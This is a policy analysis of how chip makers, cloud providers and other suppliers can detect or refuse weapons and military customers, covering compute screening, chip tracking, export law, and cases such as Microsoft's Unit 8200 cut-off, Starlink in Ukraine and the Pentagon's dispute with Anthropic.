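Customer screening means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Banks already do this, under the name "know your customer", to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim proposed a version for cloud computing in 2023, and the two of them worked out the technical side with Fist and other co-authors the following year. Their scheme is for frontier models, so it starts with the size of the order:

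1. The provider lists the combinations of chips and networking it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Customers who want anything smaller skip the remaining checks.
2. The provider runs or simulates known kinds of work on those combinations, records measurements such as power use and network traffic, and sets thresholds or trains a classifier to tell the kinds apart.
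3. When a customer asks for one of the listed combinations, the provider verifies its identity.
4. The customer declares what it intends to do.
5. The provider compares the declaration with what its classifier detects, and its staff investigate when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can reduce its access, stop a particular job, close the account or report the customer to the government. For customers with something to hide, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can involve commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a company.

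The provider can use its invoices to calculate the most compute that any single job could have used, without seeing the customer's code. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 100 days, at the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, gets about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly enough to train DeepSeek-V3, but the provider could rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold for general-purpose models in President Biden's revoked order, because the customer had less than a twentieth of that compute.

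A threshold that high misses most of the weapons in this reference. Training YOLOv5x takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so a customer could train it five million times before reaching 10^26. Lowering the threshold enough to catch a drone developer would mean screening almost everyone who rents an AI chip, including students. The scheme is therefore much more promising for detecting a government training a large model than for detecting a drone workshop.

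Customers who exceed the threshold can still avoid attention in several ways. They can hide who owns them, for instance behind a company registered in another country. The provider then verifies a real company without learning who is behind it. They can also rent through a reseller, so the provider screens the reseller and has to rely on it to screen its own customers.

A customer can also split its work among providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in banking, where criminals break up a large payment to stay below the amount that a bank must report. Suppose ten providers each host a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, one after another. Each supplies only 10^25 FLOP, but would still have to provide 29,000 chips for ten days to finish the run on schedule, which is a conspicuous order. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers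 to record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation, and to report both in a standard form so that regulators can add up the figures.

### Classifying work from outside

A provider can learn something about a job without opening any files, because different kinds of work use the hardware differently. Large-scale training keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips exchange data in regular bursts but send little to the outside world. A public chatbot exchanges messages with the internet all day and is busier at some hours than others.

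Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data could tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Researchers studying other high-performance computing have reached similar accuracy, in some cases from power use alone.

These results concern the model's design, not its purpose. A classifier might recognise that a customer is training an image-recognition network instead of a language model, but it can't determine whether the network will help a car avoid pedestrians or a drone target people. It could detect some false declarations, such as a customer claiming to render films while training a large model, but not a weapons developer who truthfully declares that it is training an image-recognition model.

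Accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data centre too. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so the jobs resembled each other more than real customers' work does. None of the jobs were disguised, whereas a customer with a strong motive could slow its work down or add pointless calculations. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification among the field's unsolved problems.

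### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing lets a customer use a rented machine without trusting the company that owns it. The processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area of memory that the provider's administrators can't read. Before sending anything, the customer requests a signed statement from the processor identifying its hardware and software, and releases the key to its data only if the statement is correct. Nvidia has built this feature into its data-centre chips since the H100, and hospitals and banks want it to protect patient and financial records.

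Confidential mode prevents a provider looking for weapons projects from reading a customer's files, even when the provider has a good reason to. It also removes some of the measurements a classifier would use. The H100 switches off its performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to guess what the chip is processing. The provider can still measure power use and network traffic from outside, and it still has the invoices. It could use these to estimate how much compute a customer used, but it would have less idea of what kind of work the customer was doing.

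The same technology could make customers more transparent. A customer could prove that it had run a particular program, or trained only on data that an inspector had approved, without showing the program or the data to the provider. Heim and colleagues think the technology needs more development before providers can offer it widely. Providers would also have to require the proof as a condition of service, because a weapons project would probably not volunteer it. Even then, a proof that a customer trained a vehicle detector on approved photographs wouldn't show how the customer used the detector after downloading it.

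### Twenty weapons projects among 100,000 customers

Because weapons projects are rare among a cloud provider's customers, even an accurate check for them produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are weapons projects, and its check catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other customers. The check would flag 19 weapons projects and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real.

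In general, if a share *p* of customers are weapons projects, and the check catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, this share depends mainly on *f*. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch one more project but would not reduce the number of false alarms.

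| Check | Weapons projects flagged, out of 20 | Innocent customers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged | 19 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Two independent checks, each 95% and 1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 95% and 1%, but only on the 200 largest customers, 4 of them weapons projects | 4 | 2 | 66% |

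In the original example, a provider that refused every customer it flagged would turn away about 53 innocent customers for each weapons project. If it investigated them instead, and each investigation took two days, it would need nine or ten full-time investigators. A company the size of Amazon could afford that, but a small provider would be more tempted to ignore the flags.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but often they will be related. The classifier may flag a company that surveys farms by drone because the company trains models on aerial photographs, and an investigator may then suspect it because it buys drones. Screening only the largest customers also gives reasonable results, but it misses 16 of the 20 projects in the example.

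The organisers of a weapons project can try another provider if one catches them. If each of the 21 sizeable cloud companies counted earlier independently catches 95% of weapons projects, the chance that all of them catch a particular one is 0.95^21, or 34%. That leaves about a two-in-three chance that at least one provider fails to recognise the project, even if every provider wants to refuse. Sharing alarms among providers would help, but it would also spread false alarms, which might cut an innocent customer off everywhere.

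### Location checks and usage limits on the chip

Chipmakers could learn more about their chips after selling them if the chips sent back information. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away by cable. A reply from Beijing to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by putting a copy of the key on another computer near the server.

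Nvidia already has such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses communication delays and data reported by the servers to check whether chips are at their authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, adds that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in US government audits. Even if each of those chips had the computing power of two or three H100s, together they would make up only about 2% of the world's Nvidia computing power at the end of 2025.

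Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not a university from an air force laboratory across town. More precise measurements wouldn't solve the problem, because the university might be working for the air force. A location check can reveal diversion (the passing of goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one), but not what the chips are being used for.

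Chips could also be designed to limit how they are used. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described two such designs in 2024. In one, a chip runs at full speed only if its owner regularly obtains a new licence. In the other, chips can exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group, which makes it impractical to combine thousands of them for a large training run. Licences could let a supplier cut off a customer after the sale, which chipmakers currently can't do, but somebody would still have to discover that the customer was building a weapon. The limit on groups would obstruct the training of large civilian models as much as military ones, and it wouldn't affect a drone detector trained on a single chip.

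Nvidia has objected most strongly to mechanisms that could switch a chip off. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in an August 2025 blog post that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device designed to let the government read private messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber also thought such features would damage trust in American technology. That risk is real, as Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia only days earlier over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. His argument is weaker against a location check, because the chip keeps working even if it fails the check.

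Nvidia's position on tracking has also changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this, but two and a half weeks later it decided to make its own tool compulsory for some customers, which makes his account easier to believe.

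### The Chip Security Act

The bill Foster supports, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify where their AI chips are. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It came close to becoming law at the end of 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which includes requirements for companies to track their chips. The House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson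 and Freifeld, 2026).

An earlier draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), suggests how the tracking might work, though negotiators may have changed the details since. The draft gave the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Instead of a signal from the chip, companies could use regular inspections of the buyer's site, or statements by a reliable company that keeps continuous control of the chips and can account for all of them. The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers, and could waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

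Several exceptions limited what the draft could do about weapons. It didn't direct the department to require kill switches or anything else that might hinder a chip's operation. It covered only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would have left out the Jetson modules that investigators found in Russian weapons. It also didn't apply to chips inside the United States.

The draft's most useful provision for recognising weapons projects was a register. The department could record the location and current end user of every exported chip, and require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information. A supplier could then learn that a chip had moved from a car maker to an arms maker, if the new owner's name was genuine and the department shared the information with suppliers, which the draft didn't require it to do.

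### What the law requires a supplier to know

US export rules already restrict some sales based on how the buyer will use the product. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use its product for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain missiles and drones, in countries the rules specify. This applies to any product under US export jurisdiction, even one that normally needs no licence. Further rules cover military uses and military intelligence services in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. None of these rules restrict sales to the US armed forces.

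Under the export rules, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer this knowledge from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. The Commerce Department's guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information. But the same guidance says that an exporter doesn't have to check a customer's statements unless there is a red flag, such as a buyer who doesn't know what the product does.

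On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department explained how these rules apply to training AI models. A company may need a licence if it knows that its chips will train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This applies to exporting the chips to a cloud provider, to a cloud provider that changes how it uses chips it already has, and to Americans who help with the training. Including Americans' help matters because US rules have not generally treated renting out a chip as exporting it. Congress and the department have since tried to cover such rentals with measures on remote access.

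The department published a list of red flags the same day. They include a buyer that ordered no advanced chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022, and a data centre whose operator can't show that it has enough power and cooling for the chips. A supplier can check both easily. But they are better at exposing front companies than weapons projects, because an established firm with a properly equipped data centre would raise neither flag even if it was developing weapons.

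The knowledge standard puts suppliers at a disadvantage if they screen customers more carefully than the law requires. A company that reads its customers' declarations and runs a classifier collects evidence that prosecutors could later use against it, while a competitor that asks nothing may truthfully say that it saw no red flags. Requiring every large provider to screen its customers would remove this disadvantage. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in early 2024, but those checks would not show what a customer plans to use the computing for.

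### Suits by Ukrainian victims

In December 2025 dozens of Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics, but not Nvidia, in Texas state court. They accused the companies of negligently letting their components reach Russia and Iran, whose drones and missiles had killed or injured the plaintiffs or their relatives. Their lawyers argued that the companies failed to control resale despite ample warning from investigators, who had for years published lists of American parts in Russian weapons.

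To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused their injuries. They don't have to prove that it knew about a particular sale. Causation is hard to prove when a chip costs a few dollars and passes through several resellers. The defendants can argue that Russia would have bought the part elsewhere, and that its decision to fire the missile, rather than their sale, caused the harm. The published lists make it harder for them to argue that nobody could have foreseen the use.

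The Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold suppliers responsible for what distant customers do, although its rulings interpreted federal laws on aiding wrongdoing, not Texas negligence law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers kept selling to dealers they knew were supplying drug cartels. The Court held unanimously that this didn't amount to helping the dealers break the law, partly because Mexico hadn't identified particular criminal sales that the gun makers had assisted.

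A ruling for the Ukrainian plaintiffs would give chipmakers a financial reason to trace their products past the first buyer. But tracing every resale of a $249 module could cost more than the profit on the sale. A manufacturer might find it cheaper to drop its riskiest distributors, including some that supply mainly students and small businesses.

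## What happened when suppliers refused military customers?

Few suppliers have publicly refused a military customer. In the best-documented case, Microsoft cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025. The unit had already moved its data elsewhere, and Israeli officials said it lost nothing. SpaceX's restrictions on its Starlink satellite service in the Ukraine war had much larger effects, because neither army could quickly find a comparable service.

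### Palestinian phone calls on Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, similar to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and its staff described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

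The journalists published their findings on 6 August 2025, based on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents. In July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio. Not all of it belonged to Unit 8200, because other military units also used Azure. The Guardian later put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, about three-quarters of the 10,500 terabytes estimated earlier for a year of calls.

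Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks. Microsoft said it had thought its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. One intelligence source doubted that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have known so little, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

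### Fifty days from publication to cut-off

Microsoft had already carried out one review after earlier press reports and employee complaints. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). On 15 August, nine days after the new press investigation came out, it announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

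In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a letter to employees, Microsoft's president wrote that the lawyers had read the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the Israeli Defence Ministry's files (Smith, 2025). These records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

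On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its other business with the ministry. The Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would keep the unit's surveillance from moving to one of them, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

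Unit 8200 had apparently already moved the calls out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented on this to the Guardian, whose report appears in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, alleges that Microsoft made the move easier. In a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator, it said the transfer began on 7 August and finished before Microsoft opened its review on 15 August. It submitted screenshots from whistleblowers, which it says show Microsoft raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. If the unit did move 8,000 terabytes in those eight days, it averaged about 93 gigabits a second, so the limits could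 well have mattered. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this one chose to move it, and that the transfer did not impede the investigation. Microsoft added that the customer now stores the data with another provider, which it didn't name.

Microsoft told Israeli officials about its decision roughly a week before announcing it, but the unit had already had 50 days' warning from the article. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to the country. In the summer of 2025, when a reporter asked senior cyber defence officers whether the army was ready for American companies to stop supplying it, one replied "Of course," according to Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit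 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*.

To stop the customer from moving the archive, Microsoft would have had to freeze the account as soon as the article appeared, before it knew whether the allegations were true. Few customers would trust a cloud provider that did this routinely.

### Effects on Israeli operations

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that military officials also said the unit had backed up its data and lost none of it. The officials had a reason to deny damage even if there was some, because admitting it would have encouraged campaigners to demand more refusals. But the early transfer makes it believable that the unit lost no recordings.

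It is less clear whether the unit could use the recordings as well as before. Officers needed to search and play the calls, and they needed AI services to process them. Ynet estimated that moving to a new provider could take months, because the unit would have to adapt its systems and train people as well as copy files. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, says the decision "dimmed the lights in a Tel Aviv data room". But it offers no evidence of lost capability, and it was written to persuade Israel to build its own computing capacity.

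By May 2026 Israeli defence units had reportedly moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simple products such as desktop software. The Defence Ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides wanted a smaller one, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. So Microsoft may have lost much more business than it refused. Some of that business might have gone anyway, because civilian ministries were also leaving Microsoft for Amazon and Google, which had won the government's main cloud contract, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026).

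Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026, as did several other managers. Globes attributes his departure to an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. In its notice, *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), Microsoft said only that he would pursue a new path in technology and AI. According to Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*, some of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists, and the inquiry examined their conflicting loyalties. A supplier's headquarters can therefore fail to recognise a military project even when its local staff know about it.

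The inquiry ended in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how customers use its products, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It still sells the ministry Azure and AI services, including translation, which leaves a large gap in the refusal. The Associated Press had found that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls before checking them against its own targeting systems.

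No wider refusal had followed by late 2026. On 7 December, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups allege that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands still run important parts of the app, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

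### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google may not be free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. The parties kept its terms secret, according to IsraelValley's *« Project Nimbus ». Google et Amazon ont signé un contrat* (2026). But a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry told reporters in 2021 that the tender did not allow the companies to shut off services under pressure from a boycott, or to deny them to particular government bodies.

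In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked ministry documents, including a final version of the Nimbus agreement. The outlets reported that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israel may use the services for anything its own law permits, as long as it doesn't infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut off service anyway would face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. The journalists' sources said Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus and had hurt its chances by refusing some of Israel's demands.

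The documents also described a secret signal for telling Israel when a foreign court had ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and forbidden it to disclose the order. The company would pay the Israeli government a sum based on the telephone code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1). The companies responded mainly to this allegation. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no processes for getting round its confidentiality obligations under lawful orders. Neither reply made clear whether the company could stop serving a military unit.

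Google said in 2024 that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the contract isn't aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Israel Democracy Institute also thinks acceptable-use clauses bind Israel, and fears the companies could use them to switch services off. However, The Intercept reported in December 2024 that Nimbus is governed by specially adjusted terms instead of Google's usual ones. These accounts are partly compatible, because a contract can prohibit a use without letting the supplier cut off service in response.

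Amazon could physically close an account despite a contract, but penalties could make that expensive. Their size isn't public. The lost revenue would hardly matter, because by the market figures given earlier, Amazon's cloud business takes in about $44 billion a quarter, and even the whole of Nimbus would be worth less than 3% of that. An Israeli court might also order the companies to keep the service running, and it could enforce the order because the data centres are in Israel.

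### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink connects small portable dishes to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. Ukraine's forces began to depend on it soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, using it to talk to units, direct artillery and control some drones. No other satellite network offered fast connections to thousands of small dishes.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection to SpaceX's Starlink satellite network near the coast and drifted ashore. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage there. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it. Musk said that agreeing would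 have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with naval drones on 29 October, so the refusal seems to have delayed such an attack by only about six weeks.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a Starlink shutdown over parts of the front in late September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking territory. At least 100 dishes lost service, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, in the Kherson region, stalled as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine still retook the town in November 2022.

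In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, though it still accepted military communications. Ukraine could fly many of its drones over ordinary radio links, so the restriction had less effect than a full shutdown would have.

Russia was never an authorised customer, but its troops got Starlink dishes through middlemen. By January 2026 they were attaching the dishes to attack drones, which made the drones harder to jam. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help. The company began disconnecting dishes that were moving too fast, and in early February it limited service in Ukraine to dishes on an approved list kept with the Ukrainian government. Russian units along the front lost their connections and reportedly had to use radio links, cables and slower satellite systems.

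Later that month, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to AFP's analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought Russian forces' loss of Starlink had probably helped. How much it helped is unclear, because Ukraine was also attacking where Russian lines were weak.

SpaceX could cut off the Russians because every dish has a unique identifying number and has to keep connecting to the company's satellites. But SpaceX could not easily tell a Russian dish from a Ukrainian one a few kilometres away, so it relied on Ukraine to identify the Ukrainian dishes.

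### DJI's halt to drone sales

The Chinese company DJI is the world's largest maker of small camera drones. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used its drones to find targets and drop grenades. In March 2022 Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, publicly accused DJI of helping Russia, and a large German electronics chain stopped selling DJI products. On 26 April DJI said it would temporarily suspend business in both countries while it reviewed its legal obligations. A spokesperson told Reuters the aim was to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat.

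DJI's suspension covered only its own business in Russia and Ukraine, so buyers turned to shops and wholesalers elsewhere. The New York Times reported in March 2023, citing Russian customs data, that nearly 70 Chinese exporters had shipped over $12 million of drones and drone parts to Russia in the year after the invasion, including DJI drones. At around $2,000 each, $12 million would buy 6,000 small drones, and the customs data may not include drones that volunteers carried in.

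Ukraine bought even more. In 2023 its prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said it was buying 60% of the world's supply of DJI's Mavic drones. That may be an exaggeration, but it suggests that the halt in sales did not make the drones scarce.

Like Nvidia with its Jetson modules, DJI had little control over where its drones went after the first sale.

### Notice and switching time

| Refusal | What prompted it | Warning to the user | What the user turned to | Reported effect |
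| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Press investigation | 50 days | Another cloud provider | None, according to Israeli officials |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Musk's fear of escalation | None | Another attack about six weeks later | The first attack failed |
| Starlink and Russian units, 2026 | Request from Ukraine | Days | Radio, cable and slower satellites | Lost communications, and probably some territory |
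| DJI, 2022 | Drones' use in combat and public criticism | Little | Resellers | Little visible effect |

The harm from a refusal depends on how long the user needs to switch and how much warning it gets. If the notice is shorter than the switch, the user goes without the service for the difference. Unit 8200 needed perhaps eight days to copy its archive and had 50 days' notice, so it had no gap in storage. If rebuilding the tools for searching and translating calls took 90 days, it might have gone without them for 40. DJI's customers needed almost no notice because they could order from somebody else immediately. Russian units had only days to replace Starlink, and their replacements were worse.

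Publicity helped bring about Microsoft's refusal but also made it less effective. EFF, an American digital rights group, credits journalists, employees and campaigners with forcing the company to act. Microsoft's first review had found nothing, so the Guardian's sources probably mattered a lot. But Unit 8200 also read the Guardian's article and moved its data. Microsoft's shareholders were less help to the campaigners. In December 2025 they voted down a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks work, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*.

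These are only a few cases, even counting Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. Most accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. Israeli officials want to appear unharmed, campaigners want to show that pressure works, and Microsoft wants to look principled without frightening other customers. Nobody outside the Israeli military has measured how Unit 8200's work changed.

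The cases are also a biased sample, because a refusal usually makes the news only when the customer already has the service. A supplier that turns down an army's first enquiry may prevent a project without the public knowing. Microsoft says in its summary that it rejected some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It doesn't describe those requests, so outsiders can't tell whether Israel got the same help elsewhere, managed without it or abandoned the work. If unpublicised refusals often stop projects, the public cases make refusal look less effective than it is.

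### Do refusals teach armies to avoid outside suppliers?

Berger (2025), a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that frequent refusals could eventually undermine themselves, because security agencies may stop relying on private firms, particularly foreign ones. He still thinks technology companies have a responsibility to refuse abusive surveillance, since courts and governments tend to defer to security agencies. But he wants companies to be extremely cautious about cutting off an agency whose data they hold, and to publish clear rules in advance.

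One reply is that an agency also gives something up when it stops relying on outside suppliers. The Israel Democracy Institute wants Israel to have its own computing capacity but concedes that outsourcing brought efficiency and scale. Suppose an agency needs 1,000 chips for two months of heavy fighting and 300 for the rest of the year. It would pay for 5,000 chip-months if it rented as needed, but 12,000 if it owned enough chips for the busy period. Owning would then be cheaper only if a rented chip cost more than 2.4 times as much per month as an owned one.

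Money may not have been the main obstacle to Unit 8200 using its own servers. One source told +972 Magazine that sending the data to Microsoft had cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. But the unit had stored far fewer people's calls before it used Azure, perhaps because a cloud provider could add capacity faster than the military could. If a refusal sends an agency back to its own servers, its surveillance may be smaller or slower until it builds enough capacity, but after that no cloud provider can cut it off.

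So far Israel's defence units seem mostly to have replaced Microsoft with Amazon and Google. This fits a variation on Berger's argument, in which agencies keep using private firms but choose ones that have promised not to cut them off. Berger also suggests that US lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in such cut-offs.

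## Can a government override or punish a refusal?

A supplier that refuses to sell to a foreign army risks losing a customer and perhaps being sued. If it refuses its own country's armed forces, the government can also order it to sell, exclude it from other public contracts and warn its business partners against working with it. US officials threatened or took all of these steps in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

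### Foreign armies and a supplier's own

A foreign government can fine a supplier's local subsidiary, seize equipment on its territory, or enforce a contract such as Project Nimbus in its own courts. But it can't make an American company ship chips from Texas or reopen an account on servers in the Netherlands.

The supplier's home government has more power, and it may want the foreign army supplied. The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" to include military assistance to foreign nations, so the US government could try to order an American company to supply an ally that the company had turned away. There is no public sign that it considered this when Microsoft cut off Unit 8200.

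### Orders to supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed by Congress in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. Officials do this by rating orders. A DO-rated order takes priority over ordinary commercial orders, and a DX-rated order takes priority over both. The Pentagon has placed around 300,000 rated orders a year, mostly routine purchases from willing sellers. Wilful disobedience is a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but offenders can also face up to a year in prison, and a court can order the company to comply.

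AI chips clearly fall under the act, which covers manufactured products and components. If Nvidia refused a Pentagon order, the government could use a rating to compel the sale and put the Pentagon ahead of customers who had been waiting for months. Cloud computing very probably falls under the act too, because the Commerce Department's rules for rated orders cover services, and providers already rent out chips as an ordinary service.

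The act is harder to apply to an AI model. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, warned Anthropic that he might use it to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Under the Commerce rules, a company can usually reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. An order for the existing model would have been for a product Anthropic already sold, but on terms it had rejected, while an order to train a version that no longer declined certain tasks would have been for a new product.

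Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were such terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the phrase refers to things like price and payment, and that Anthropic already gave military customers looser terms than everyone else. The Commerce Department can also direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

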